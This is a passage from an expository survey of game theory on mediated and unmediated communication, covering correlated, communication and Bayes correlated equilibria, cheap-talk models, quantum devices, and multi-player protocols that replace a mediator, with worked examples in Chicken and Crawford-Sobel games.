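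In some other games, entanglement replaces an informed mediator completely. *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* (Milchtaich, 2025) describes the magic square game, in which Alice learns which row of a three-by-three grid she must fill and Bob learns which column he must fill. They write +1 or −1 in each cell. Alice's numbers must multiply to +1 and Bob's to −1, and they win if they wrote the same number in the cell where the row and column cross. A device that doesn't know the row and column can make them win in eight of the nine cases, while two entangled pairs of particles let them win every time. In a similar game with three players, entanglement raises the chance of winning from 75% to 100%.

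Entanglement cannot carry messages, however. Alice can't learn from her result which measurement Bob chose, so she can't learn his type from it either. In Gerardi and Myerson's game from the previous section, Alice needs to know whether Bob is type X or type Y. With entangled particles, her expected payoff would be 2/3, the same as with no communication, while a mediator that asks Bob his type can get her 1. Entanglement doesn't help in Chicken either, where players have no private information. Auletta and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang that quantum devices add nothing to ordinary correlated equilibrium in such games.

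Milchtaich points out that incentives play no real part in the magic square and similar games, because players who win every time have no reason to deviate. In other games, a quantum device has a further advantage. Measuring a photon at 0° destroys the result that a measurement at 45° would have given, so if each type uses a different measurement, a player can read the advice for one type but never for two. It is as if she could read either the English or the French text on Cotter's sheet, but reading one erased the other. Each type must therefore prefer the measurement meant for it, much as each type in a communication equilibrium must prefer to report honestly.

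### A mediator that also knows the state of the world

The mediator in a Bayesian solution knows the players' types, but payoffs may also depend on facts that nobody's type reveals, such as whether a project is sound. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, characterise the possible outcomes when the mediator's advice can depend on these facts too. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, the mediator knows these facts (the state of the world) and all the types, and it recommends actions that the players are willing to take. As in a Bayesian solution, the players report nothing, so the equilibrium conditions only have to rule out disobedience.

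Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or unsound. An investor gains 1 by backing a sound project, loses 2 by backing an unsound one and gets 0 if she stays out. She has no private information, so a mediator that knows only her type cannot tell her anything about the project. She stays out, because investing would lose her 1/2 on average.

A mediator that knows whether the project is sound could recommend investing whenever it is sound and half the time when it is not. An investor who hears "invest" then thinks the project is sound with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. Her expected gain from investing is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, so she is just willing to obey, and she invests 75% of the time. No scheme she would obey can produce a higher rate. These recommendations make her no better off, whereas telling her the truth would earn her 1/2 on average.

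Bayes correlated equilibrium is also useful when no mediator exists. Bergemann and Morris show that it gives exactly the outcomes that can arise when players have the information described in the game, and perhaps extra signals, and play an ordinary equilibrium. An analyst who doesn't know what else the investor has seen can therefore predict that she will invest at most 75% of the time. If the analyst knew that the investor had already learned whether the project was sound, the prediction would be exactly 50%. A designer can also find the Bayes correlated equilibrium that is best for some objective and then build signals that produce it.

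Makris and Renou extend the definition to games with several stages, in which the mediator can base the advice at each stage on what has happened so far. Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, combine Bayes correlated equilibrium with belief invariance. They consider an analyst who knows only approximately each player's beliefs, including beliefs about the others' beliefs, and who doesn't know how the players' information is correlated. They call an equilibrium robust if every game close to the analyst's model has an equilibrium close to the original one, and they give a sufficient condition for robustness.

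### Matching the definition to the mediator

Milchtaich (2014) studies which outcomes each kind of mechanism can implement, where a mechanism is any outside source of messages. He sorts mechanisms by whether a player's message depends on her own type, depends on the others' types, is random, and is independent of the other players' messages. He also distinguishes messages that depend on a type from messages that reveal something about it. In the exclusive-or game, for example, the coin-tossing mediator's messages depend on both bits but reveal neither player's bit to the other.

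Without private information, these distinctions produce only three classes of outcome: pure, mixed and correlated equilibria. With private information, they produce seven if incentives are ignored. If players must be willing to follow their messages, the number rises to 14 or 15, and if they must also report their types honestly, it is 15, 16 or 17. Milchtaich leaves open whether a few of the classes coincide.

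The increase from seven comes from distinguishing mechanisms that can tailor a message to the recipient's type from those that can't. Telling a player what her other types would have heard is harmless if incentives don't matter, but if they do, the extra information may lead her to disobey. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a player initially thinks her opponent is equally likely to be either of two types. Advice to play L raises the probability of one of them to 0.6, and she is willing to obey. If she also learns that she would have heard L as her other type, the probability rises to almost 0.7, which is above the 2/3 at which L stops being her best action.

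The choice of definition therefore depends on what the mediator can observe and whether it can keep advice for different types separate. The strategic form suits a device that has no information about the players and can't stop them from reading all of its instructions. If the device can show each type only its own instructions, the agent normal form is suitable. Communication equilibrium suits a mediator that has to ask players about their costs or preferences. The Bayesian solution fits only a mediator with its own reliable source of information about the types, and Bayes correlated equilibrium requires it to know the state of the world as well. If players also insist that the advice reveal nothing about them to the others, we need to add belief invariance.

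Computation can also affect the choice. Auletta and colleagues note that finding the best strategic form equilibrium is NP-hard, even when all players have the same payoffs, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. But the best communication equilibrium can be found by solving a linear programme.

A mediator's knowledge may not fit any of these definitions exactly. For example, a platform may hold records about its users, but if the users supplied them knowing their purpose, they had the same reasons to lie as players reporting to a mediator. Milchtaich sketches a more general model in which messages can depend on both true and reported types. In this model, the mediator might see only a checksum of the true types, a single number calculated from all of them, and so could tell that somebody had lied but perhaps not who.

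## What two players can achieve by talking

Every mediator described so far is an outsider whom the players have to trust. Two players without such an outsider can still talk to each other, and the public coin is the easiest device for them to replace by talking.

### A coin toss by conversation

If Alice tosses a coin in private and tells Bob the result, she can report whichever side suits her. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns solved this problem in 1968, in reports commissioned by the US disarmament agency (Forges 2019, *Games with incomplete information*). In their jointly controlled lottery, Alice and Bob each name 0 or 1 at the same moment. The result is 0 if their numbers match and 1 if they differ.

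Suppose Bob names each bit with probability 1/2 and Alice names 0 with probability r. The bits match with probability

r · 1/2 + (1 − r) · 1/2 = 1/2.

Alice's choice of r drops out, so she cannot change the odds, and by the same argument Bob cannot change them if Alice randomises evenly. For other odds, the players can each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1, add the two and keep the remainder after dividing by n. Every remainder is equally likely as long as at least one player picks each number with equal probability. The players must speak simultaneously, because if Bob heard Alice's number first, he could choose the result.

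### Why talk leaves Chicken at 3 each

In Chicken, the lottery gives each driver an expected payoff of 3, the same as a public coin. The two drivers cannot both expect more by talking, however long or elaborate the conversation.

To see why, take any equilibrium of a game in which Alice and Bob talk and then act, and consider one complete conversation that can occur in it. Each player may have tossed private coins to decide what to say. The two sets of tosses were independent at the start, and each message depended only on the speaker's own tosses and on earlier messages, which both players heard. The conversation therefore rules out some of Alice's possible tosses and some of Bob's, but each of her remaining possibilities is compatible with each of his. Their tosses are still independent, and so are the actions based on them. Each player's action must also be a best reply to the other's,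 or that player would gain by changing it after this conversation. So the players end every conversation by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The overall outcome is an average of Nash equilibria, weighted by how likely each conversation is. Jointly controlled lotteries can produce any such average, so with complete information talk achieves exactly the convex hull of the Nash equilibria. The mediator's outcome in Chicken, 10/3 each, lies outside this hull. Vida and Forges (2011) start from this limit in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*. Cryptography can overcome the limit, but only by assuming that the players' computing power is bounded.

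### Revealing and compromising

Players with private information can use talk to share facts as well as to pick an equilibrium. In the exclusive-or game, for example, Alice can tell Bob her bit. She then answers 0, he answers 1 only if both bits are 1, and they always win. Alice has no reason to lie, because both players want the same thing. When their interests differ, the listener has to consider what each type of speaker would gain from sending the message he heard.

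Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, characterised the equilibrium payoffs that talk can produce in any two-person game where one player is better informed than the other. They found that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even though only one side has anything to reveal. The conversation alternates between two kinds of step:

- **Revelation.** The informed player sends a message whose odds depend on her type, and the listener updates his beliefs. A type that sometimes sends one message and sometimes another must expect the same payoff from both, or she would always send the better one. The listener's belief changes, but the informed player's expected payoff does not.
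- **Compromise.** The players hold a jointly controlled lottery to decide how to continue. What they say in it has nothing to do with anyone's type, so the listener's belief stays the same while the expected payoffs change.

A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. Beliefs behave like this under Bayes' rule, since the listener cannot expect his own opinion to shift in a particular direction. Expected payoffs do too. Aumann and Hart track both together, in a process that mathematicians call a dimartingale because only one of the two may change at each step. A payoff is an equilibrium payoff of the game with talk if such a process can start from it, at the listener's initial belief, and end at points where the players are in equilibrium without talking further. (For a type that never sends one of the messages, the calculation uses a notional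 payoff.)

Aumann and Hart had already found a geometric example, known as the four frogs, of a process that no fixed number of steps can complete. In one version, each point pairs the listener's belief with the informed player's payoff. The conversation starts at (1/3, 1/3) and can end only at (1/3, 0), (0, 2/3), (2/3, 1) or (1, 1/3).

| Current belief and payoff | Next step | Half the time, talk ends at | Otherwise it moves to |
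|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | Compromise | (1/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (1/3, 2/3) | Revelation | (0, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| (2/3, 2/3) | Compromise | (2/3, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (2/3, 1/3) | Revelation | (1, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) |

Each starting point is halfway between the two points that may follow it, as a martingale requires. After four steps without an ending, the players are back where they began. The conversation ends with probability 1, after two steps on average. But if the players set a deadline, the last step would have to lead to two of the four end points, and these would need to share either a belief or a payoff. No two of them do, so the last step is impossible. The same reasoning rules out the step before it, and so on back to the first, so the players cannot start the conversation if it has any deadline.

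Forges showed in 1984 that a game can generate this pattern, and she later presented the game as a story about an employer and a job applicant who may have any of several preferences over tasks. Whatever her preferences, the applicant expects a much higher payoff from a conversation without a deadline than from one with a fixed number of rounds.

The characterisation is hard to apply. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) calls it "as beautiful as it is intractable" for the model it studies, because using it there seems as difficult as finding all the equilibria directly. That model is still the best one for measuring how much less players can achieve by talking than with a mediator.

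### An adviser who always wants more

Crawford and Sobel introduced the model in 1982. A sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver doesn't know θ and must choose an action y. His payoff is −(y − θ)², so he wants to match θ. The sender's payoff is −(y − θ − b)², so she wants an action higher than θ by b, her bias. She might be a department head who knows what a project should cost and would like a slightly larger budget.

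One formula covers every way of communicating in this model. Let V be the receiver's expected payoff and U(0) the payoff of the lowest type of sender, the one who sees θ = 0. In any equilibrium, with or without a mediator,

V = (U(0) − b(1 − b))/3.

The derivation starts with the receiver, who does best to choose the average value of θ given what he has heard. His expected loss is then the remaining variance in θ, the average action is 1/2, and yθ and y² both average 1/3 + V. The sender's expected payoff over all values of θ is V − b².

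The sender must not gain by imitating a type slightly above or below her own, so her payoff must change with θ at the rate 2(ȳ(θ) − θ − b), where ȳ(θ) is the average action at θ. Adding up these changes from 0 and averaging over θ gives her an expected payoff of U(0) + 2E[(1 − θ)(ȳ(θ) − θ − b)]. Substituting the receiver's averages turns this into U(0) − 2V − b. Setting it equal to V − b² gives the formula.

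U(0) is at most 0, so V is at most −b(1 − b)/3. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that a mediator can reach this bound for every bias below 1/2. They also proved that a scheme is optimal exactly when the lowest type is certain to get her favourite action, b.

When the bias is 1/5 and the receiver has no information, he chooses 1/2 and his expected payoff is −1/12, or about −0.0833. U(0) is −(0.5 − 0.2)² = −0.09, which agrees with the formula.

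Crawford and Sobel showed that if the sender can send one message, she can only say which of several intervals θ lies in. Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.8, so at most two fit, 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.05 or 0.55. When θ is at the cut-off, 0.1, the sender wants the action to be 0.3, which is 0.25 from either midpoint, so she is indifferent between the two messages. The receiver's payoff is −(0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = −0.0608.

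The best mediator also uses two actions, 0.2 and 0.6. It recommends 0.2 if the sender reports a number below 0.2. If she reports a higher number, it recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16. After a recommendation of 0.6, the receiver knows that θ is between 0.2 and 1, where the average is 0.6. A recommendation of 0.2 usually follows a low report but sometimes a high one, and the average of θ after it is (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6)/0.25 = 0.2. The receiver is therefore willing to follow both recommendations. A sender at the cut-off of 0.2 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.2 and 0.6, so she is willing to tell the truth. The receiver's payoff is −0.16/3 = −0.0533.

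This mediator works by adding noise. It would not help if it only passed on or held back what the sender said, because she could do that herself. The noise makes each message less informative, but it leads the receiver to respond to a low message with 0.2 rather than 0.05, so more senders are willing to admit that θ is low. At this bias, that effect outweighs the loss of information.

### What extra rounds and noisy channels recover

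Without the mediator, the sender would have to add the noise herself, and a sender with a high θ would never choose to send the low message. A public lottery would not help either, because the receiver would see the outcome and adjust for it. Krishna and Morgan found in 2004 that the players can still recover part of the mediator's advantage by talking for a second round.

At a bias of 1/5, their conversation begins with the sender saying whether θ lies in a wide middle interval, from about 0.14 to 0.97. If it does, the receiver chooses the midpoint, about 0.55. If it doesn't, they hold a jointly controlled lottery. With probability 0.41, talk ends and the receiver chooses about 0.23, the average of θ over the two remaining ends. Otherwise the sender says which end θ is in, and the receiver chooses about 0.07 for the low end or 0.985 for the high end. A sender whose θ is just below 0.97 would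 prefer 0.985 to 0.55, but the risk of getting 0.23 keeps her from claiming that θ is outside the middle. The chance of getting 0.23 also makes admitting to a low θ more attractive, so the low interval can extend to 0.14 rather than 0.1.

| How they communicate at b = 1/5 | Lowest type's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −0.0900 | −0.0833 |
| One message | −0.0225 | −0.0608 |
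| Krishna and Morgan's two rounds | −0.0107 | −0.0569 |
| Best mediator | 0 | −0.0533 |

The single message raises the receiver's payoff by 0.0225, and the mediator raises it by another 0.0075. The second round of talk achieves about half of the mediator's additional gain. An arbitrator, whose decision binds the receiver, could raise the payoff much more. The best arbitrator gives the sender whatever she asks for up to a cap of 0.8, and the receiver's payoff is then −0.0293.

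Chen and colleagues examined longer conversations in which one answer and one lottery result always end the talk. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.35), they proved each additional round raises the best payoff within this class. The payoffs gradually approach those of unlimited talk, so a deadline does not destroy the conversation as it does with the four frogs. Chen and colleagues don't know whether any equilibrium outside this class does better when there are more than two rounds.

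No conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the mediator at a bias of 1/5. To match it, the lowest type would have to get the action 0.2 for certain. Goltsman and colleagues proved that 0.2 would then have to be the action for every θ in some interval starting at 0, and for no θ above it. Since the receiver chooses the average, that interval must run from 0 to 0.4. But a sender just below 0.4 wants almost 0.6 and would get 0.2. By imitating a higher type, she could guarantee an action between 0.4 and 0.7, which is always closer to what she wants than 0.2. The same argument applies to every bias between 1/8 and 1/2, though they could not extend it to conversations without a deadline.

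When the bias is 1/8 or less, another of Krishna and Morgan's two-round conversations does exactly as well as the best mediator. When the bias is above 1/4, a single message conveys nothing, but a conversation that includes a lottery still helps up to a bias of 1/√8. When Goltsman and colleagues wrote, nobody had found an informative conversation for larger biases, although a mediator is useful up to a bias of 1/2.

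A faulty communication channel can take the mediator's place. Blume, Board and Kawamura studied a channel that sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random number between 0 and 1. At a bias of 1/5, it should replace one message in 16. Senders with θ above 0.2 all send an agreed number, and the others pick a number at random. A random replacement practically never matches the agreed number, so the receiver takes that number as a sign of a high θ and chooses 0.6. Any other number may come from a sender with a low θ or from the fault, and he chooses 0.2. The outcome is the same as with the best mediator. The channel can work without any information about the bias or the meaning of the messages, but the players have to rely on its error rate, and the receiver must be unable to spot a replaced message.

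### Talking with correlated signals

Players can also overcome the limits of talk if they receive correlated signals before they start talking. The signals are independent of the players' types, so the device that sends them needs no information from the players.

Forges illustrates this with a game by Salamanca. Alice is type 1 with probability 2/5 and type 2 otherwise. Bob chooses one of four actions, and Alice ranks them the same way whatever her type.

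| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's payoff** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Bob's payoff if Alice is type 1** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Bob's payoff if Alice is type 2** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Without communication, Bob chooses b and Alice gets 0. Talk can raise her expected payoff to 2. Longer conversations cannot raise it further, by a result of Lipnowski and Ravid for senders whose preferences don't depend on their type. A mediator can raise her expected payoff to 2.5.

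Alice can also get 2.5 with correlated signals and a single message to Bob, "yes" or "no". The device tells Alice either to be frank, saying "yes" as type 1 and "no" as type 2, or to say "yes" whatever her type. It tells Bob to play a after "no", and either c or d after "yes". It draws the two instructions together: "frank" with c has probability 1/4, "frank" with d has probability 1/4, and "always yes" with c has probability 1/2.

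If Alice hears "frank", saying "no" gets her 2, and saying "yes" gets her 3 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 2, so she is willing to obey. If she hears "always yes", she gets 3 by obeying. If Bob's signal is d, he knows that Alice is being frank, so "yes" means type 1 and d is his best action. If his signal is c, Alice is frank with probability 1/3. After a "yes", the two types are then equally likely, and no action gives him more than c. Each type of Alice expects 2.5, and Bob expects 4.1. In the equilibrium where talk alone gives Alice 2, Bob expects 3.93.

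Forges proved in 1985 that signals and one message can always achieve what a mediator can when one player has the information, the other makes the decision, and there are finitely many types and actions. Blume later showed that they also achieve the best mediator's outcome in Crawford and Sobel's model.

The problem is harder when both players have private information and both act, because whoever learns the useful facts first can stop cooperating. Vida and Forges solved it by hiding when the facts come out. The device secretly picks one round of the conversation as the relevant one. In every round, the players exchange messages simultaneously and can tell from them only afterwards whether that round was the relevant one. Each player can also check whether the other sent a permitted message. A player who cheats will probably do so in an irrelevant round, and the other player can punish her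 before she has learnt anything.

In a communication equilibrium, Bob can always punish Alice for cheating by acting as if she had reported an arbitrary type to the mediator. She cannot get more from this than from taking part honestly, because she could have sent that report herself and ignored the advice.

With this construction, Vida and Forges implement essentially every communication equilibrium of any two-player game with finitely many types and actions. The conversation ends with probability 1, but they give an example in which no fixed number of rounds is enough. The players still have to trust an outside device, but unlike the canonical mediator, it never receives their types.

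## What three or more players can achieve by talking

When only two players talk, both hear every message. With a third player, two of them can agree on a secret code, and the third can work with information in that code without understanding it. *Mental Poker with Three or More Players* (Bárány and Füredi, 1983) uses this idea to deal cards fairly by telephone. For example, to check that they hold no card in common, Alice and Bob secretly agree on a random relabelling of the deck, and each reads a relabelled hand to Carol. She can tell whether the hands overlap but not which cards are in them.

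Two players on their own cannot deal cards fairly. Suppose the messages between Alice and Bob left open which of two hands Alice held. A fair deal never gives two players the same card, so Bob could hold no card from either hand. Alice would then know of cards that neither she nor Bob held, which a fair deal must not reveal. The messages must therefore determine Alice's hand, and Bob, who has heard them all, can work it out. With three or more players, nobody hears every message. Bárány and Füredi assume that each pair can talk in private and that players don't form coalitions, as do the protocols that replace a mediator.

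### Drawing in code

Gerardi gives an example of a draw in code, which we can adapt to Chicken. Suppose Carol and Dave are watching the game and have bet on the result, so the drivers don't trust either of them to mediate. The mediator's best draw gives (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) equal chances. Carol secretly assigns a number and a colour to each pair.

| Number | Pair | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (C, D) | blue |
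| 2 | (D, C) | red |
| 3 | (C, C) | green |

Carol tells Dave which colour goes with each number, but not which pair of actions goes with it. She tells Alice that red means "dare" and that the other two colours mean "chicken out". Dave picks a number at random, say 2, and tells Alice its colour, red, so she dares. Carol doesn't know which number Dave picked, Dave doesn't know what the colours mean, and Alice learns only her own action. Carol and Dave can instruct Bob in the same way, using a separate set of colours.

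Carol or Dave can break this scheme by lying. If Dave gives Alice the colour for number 2 and Bob the colour for number 1, both drivers dare and crash. To catch such lies, the players need somebody else to send a second copy of every message.

### A protocol for four players

Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more players can replace the mediator by talking to each other. Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, give a version for exactly four players. The description below leaves out a few unneeded messages.

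The probabilities must be rational numbers, meaning fractions of whole numbers. The players can then make a list, known to everybody, of equally likely tickets that each stand for one combination of actions. For probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, they need six tickets: three for the first combination, two for the second and one for the third.

In step 1, the players create their secrets. Alice picks a random relabelling f of the tickets and tells Carol. Bob picks a random ticket x and tells Dave. The drawn ticket is f(x), and nobody knows both f and x. Each player's recommendation also has its own secret code (α for Alice, β for Bob, γ for Carol and δ for Dave), which is another random relabelling shared by two of the other players.

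| Player | Part of the draw she or he knows | Codes she or he knows |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f | β, γ |
| Bob | x | γ, δ |
| Carol | f | α, δ |
| Dave | x | α, β |

Finally, each player has a mask m, a random relabelling that the other three players know and she doesn't.

In steps 2 and 3, each player learns the drawn ticket in her own code. Bob, for example, knows x but must not learn f. Alice and Dave each send him βm, which means "apply m, then β". Alice and Carol each send him m⁻¹f, where m⁻¹ undoes m. When Bob combines the two, the mask m cancels, leaving βf, which he applies to x to get βf(x). He still knows neither β nor f. For every possible f, exactly one β fits the messages he received, so he still considers every ticket equally likely.

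The full list of deliveries is below. In each row, m is the recipient's own mask, and both players in brackets send the message.

| Step | Recipient | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob | βm (Alice, Dave), m⁻¹f (Alice, Carol), αm (Carol, Dave) | βf(x), and αf for use in step 3 |
| 2 | Dave | δm (Bob, Carol), m⁻¹f (Alice, Carol), γm (Alice, Bob) | δf(x), and γf for use in step 3 |
| 3 | Alice | αfm⁻¹ (Bob, Carol), m(x) (Bob, Dave) | αf(x) |
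| 3 | Carol | γfm⁻¹ (Alice, Dave), m(x) (Bob, Dave) | γf(x) |

In step 4, the two players who know a code tell its owner which of the owner's actions each coded ticket stands for. Alice and Dave might tell Bob that coded tickets 2 and 5 mean "dare" and the rest mean "chicken out". Bob can now read off his action. Several tickets may give him that action, and he can't tell which of them was drawn, so he knows exactly as much about the others' actions as he would from a mediator's advice.

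A single player has three ways to cheat. She can bias her choice of secrets in step 1, but f(x) is equally likely to be any ticket as long as either f or x is random, just as in a jointly controlled lottery. She can send a false message later, but the recipient will see that the two copies differ. Or she can disobey her recommendation, but she gains nothing by it because the outcome is a correlated equilibrium and she knows no more than a mediator would have told her.

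### What happens to a liar

To deter lying, players must be able to punish it as well as detect it. In Bárány's equilibrium, as Gerardi describes it, a player who receives two different copies of a message stops the conversation and reports the problem. The players then check the record of past messages and identify the liar. The others choose actions that hold her payoff as low as possible, and they punish anyone who raises a false alarm in the same way.

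Forges had already used this scheme in a 1990 paper on games with private information. She showed that four or more players can achieve every communication equilibrium by talking, provided the payoffs and type probabilities are rational numbers. Her construction begins with random signals that don't depend on anyone's type, and the players can draw these themselves with Bárány's protocol.

Both results concern Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats. Ben-Porath pointed out that punishing the liar may hurt the punishers, who would then rather not do it, and that a player who notices a lie may gain by keeping quiet about it.

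Ben-Porath's 2003 solution works with three or more players and uses sequential equilibrium. It requires a Nash equilibrium of the original game in which every type of every player gets less than in the communication equilibrium. The players threaten to switch to that Nash equilibrium if somebody lies, and they are willing to do so because it is an equilibrium. For some outcomes, no such threat exists. In one of Koessler and Skreta's games, for example, the only Nash equilibrium gives higher payoffs than the correlated equilibrium, so switching to it would reward the liar.

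Less is known about what three players can achieve by talking when no suitable punishment is available. Bárány found a three-player game with a correlated equilibrium that has rational probabilities, but that the players cannot achieve by talking if they choose from a finite set of messages. Forges showed that they can achieve it with a continuous range of messages.

Gerardi removed the need for punishment when there are at least five players. In his protocol, three players send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority. One sender can't change what the recipient believes by lying, so she has no reason to lie, and nobody has to check old messages. Trusting the majority is also reasonable when the messages unexpectedly disagree, because two senders are much less likely to make a mistake at once than one.

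Majority voting fails with four players because each message needs three senders and a recipient, so everyone would know it. Even with five players, the draw can no longer depend on just two secrets, because three players would have to know each secret, so at least one would know both. Gerardi therefore uses four secrets and distributes them so that each player lacks at least one.

His result covers every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities. It also covers communication equilibria with rational probabilities if honesty and obedience to the mediator are sequentially rational, as they always are when every combination of types is possible.

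### Closing the gap at four players

Laclau and colleagues obtained a similar result for four players in a different way. Their players run eleven versions of the protocol side by side, with fresh random choices in each. One is the ordinary version. In each of six others, a different pair never talks directly and instead passes messages in split form through the other two. In each of the remaining four, a different player sends nothing.

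Near the end, the players simultaneously announce the information they need to check the messages. If the ordinary version has no faults, they follow it. Otherwise, they follow the first version without faults among the six in which some pair doesn't talk directly. If all seven are faulty, they identify the liar and follow the version in which she was silent.

To identify the liar, the players each report every message they sent or received in the seven faulty versions. Honest players never contradict each other, so every contradiction involves the liar. She must contradict at least two others, because if she had lied only in her exchanges with Bob, the version in which she and Bob don't talk directly would not have been faulty. If there are no contradictions, she has reported honestly and her report shows what she did.

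Lying gains a player nothing, even though the others don't punish her, because all versions lead to the same distribution of outcomes and she cannot influence the version in which she is silent. Another player who dislikes the action she would get in that version may falsely confess to change it. The remaining two players can compare their records to see who lied first.

The proof covers correlated equilibria with rational probabilities. It uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which puts weaker restrictions than sequential equilibrium on what a player believes after something unexpected happens. Laclau and colleagues state in a remark, without writing out the proof, that the result extends to sequential equilibrium and to games with private information.

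### Probabilities that are not fractions

A finite set of equally likely tickets can't produce an irrational probability such as √2/2, or about 0.707. Gerardi solves this with a jointly controlled lottery between several equilibria that have rational probabilities. Suppose two combinations of actions should have probabilities of about 0.707 and 0.293. The players can use the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 with a chance of about 0.914, and 1/4 and 3/4 otherwise. This works if both pairs are correlated equilibria. When all payoffs are rational numbers, suitable equilibria always exist, so five or more players can achieve every correlated equilibrium by talking.

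Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, objects that the lottery tells players which equilibrium they are in, so their expected payoffs change before they act. In Wang's alternative for five or more players, three players split the desired distribution into distributions with rational probabilities, which don't have to be equilibria. They turn these into a scrambled table of encrypted recommendations. Two other players, who know the random draw but not what the entries mean, deliver each recommendation to the player it is meant for.

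Gerardi's lottery works despite the objection because players are willing to follow whichever equilibrium it selects. Wang's claim goes further for games with irrational payoffs, where some correlated equilibria may not be averages of rational ones. But the claim is only for Nash equilibrium, and players must be able to send any real number between 0 and 1. They must also repeat the draw whenever it lands on a dummy entry, so the conversation has no fixed maximum length.

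| Result | Players | Outcomes that talk can achieve | Equilibrium | What happens after a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forges, 1990 | 4 or more | All communication equilibria, if payoffs and type probabilities are rational | Nash | Punishment, possibly an empty threat |
| Bárány, 1992 | 4 or more | Correlated equilibria with rational probabilities | Nash | Punishment, possibly an empty threat |
| Ben-Porath, 2003 | 3 or more | Rational communication equilibria that every type prefers to some Nash equilibrium | Sequential | Players switch to that Nash equilibrium |
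| Gerardi, 2004 | 5 or more | All correlated equilibria if payoffs are rational, and all communication equilibria if type probabilities are also rational and every combination of types is possible | Sequential | The recipient believes the majority |
| Laclau and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | Correlated equilibria with rational probabilities | Perfect Bayesian | Players follow a version the liar could not affect |
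| Wang, 2025 | 5 or more | All correlated and communication equilibria (claimed) | Nash | The recipient compares several copies |

### Several advisers and one decision maker

*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) considers several informed people advising one decision maker, and compares the best equilibrium with a mediator to the best equilibrium with unlimited talk. With three or more advisers there are at least four players, so by the results above, talk can achieve everything the mediator can, and the mediator does not improve welfare by any measure.

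With two advisers, a mediator may still help some of the three players, but it cannot make all of them better off than they could be by talking. Suppose a mediator's outcome were better for all three than some equilibrium of the game with talk. The players could threaten to play that equilibrium if anyone lied. Abraham, Dolev and co-authors proved in 2006 that three players with such a punishment can achieve the mediator's outcome by talking.

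With a single adviser, the mediator's value depends on how many actions the decision maker has. Arieli and colleagues prove that if there are only two, a mediator cannot raise either player's best equilibrium payoff. It may still help a third party. In one of their examples, an outsider gains only when the decision maker takes an action that is bad for both players. The decision maker never takes that action in an equilibrium with talk alone, but a mediator can get them to take it a quarter of the time.

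A mediator can help both players even when there are only three actions. In another example, the state is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The adviser wants the action with the same number as the state, and the decision maker wants the next number up, with 0 following 2. Each gets 1 for a preferred action and 0 otherwise. A mediator that picks one of the two preferred actions with a fair coin gives each player 1/2 on average. In every equilibrium with talk alone, both get less. If talk gave them 1/2 each, the adviser could get 2/3 by pretending to have seen a random state and changing course when the conversation was about to rule out one of the states. The players would therefore not be in equilibrium.

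Gerardi considers a decision maker who can set the rules of the conversation but can't commit to a decision. If there are at least four experts, the parameters are rational numbers and every combination of types is possible, she can find her best communication equilibrium with a linear programme. She can then ask the group to run the protocol that produces it.

### The equilibria that remain

A protocol that can produce the mediator's outcome can also produce other outcomes. If all players expect the others to ignore the conversation, each does best to ignore it too. Alice and Bob could go through the procedure with Carol and Dave, then toss private coins for an expected payoff of 2.5 each. A mediator's advice has the same weakness. Kar, Ray and Serrano (2005), in *Multiple Equilibria as a Difficulty in Understanding Correlated Distributions*, cite an example by Ray in which disobeying the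 mediator is also an equilibrium and makes every player better off.

Kar and colleagues ask whether a better procedure could rule out every outcome except the desired one. Their designer has more power than a mediator, because the procedure turns the players' messages directly into a distribution of actions, and the players cannot disobey it. But the designer doesn't know the payoffs and must use the same procedure for every version of Chicken.

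Suppose the designer always wants the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, this equilibrium gives (C, C) a probability of 1/3. If we subtract 0.5 from every payoff except the 0 for a crash, the best correlated equilibrium gives (C, C) a probability of only 0.2 and each lopsided pair 0.4. Suppose a procedure produces this outcome in the new game. Restoring the original payoffs adds 0.5 to each driver's payoff if there is no chance of a crash, and less if there is. The equilibrium never leads to a crash, so no deviation gains more from the change than the equilibrium does, and the same messages are still an equilibrium. The procedure therefore has an equilibrium in the original game that gives (C, C) a probability of 0.2 instead of 1/3.

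This violates Maskin monotonicity, a condition that a rule must satisfy for any procedure to produce its choice as the only Nash outcome. Kar and colleagues prove that the condition fails for every rule that always selects a correlated equilibrium of Chicken in which the players never crash and each of the other three action pairs has positive probability.

Their result doesn't rule out a procedure whose Nash outcomes are the whole set of correlated equilibria, which is what Forges and Bárány originally sought. Later protocols, including Gerardi's, are each built around one chosen equilibrium. Kar and colleagues also note that a designer can avoid the problem in Chicken by accepting an outcome arbitrarily close to the desired one, because a small chance of a crash can then separate games that would otherwise share an equilibrium.

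## Cryptography in place of the mediator

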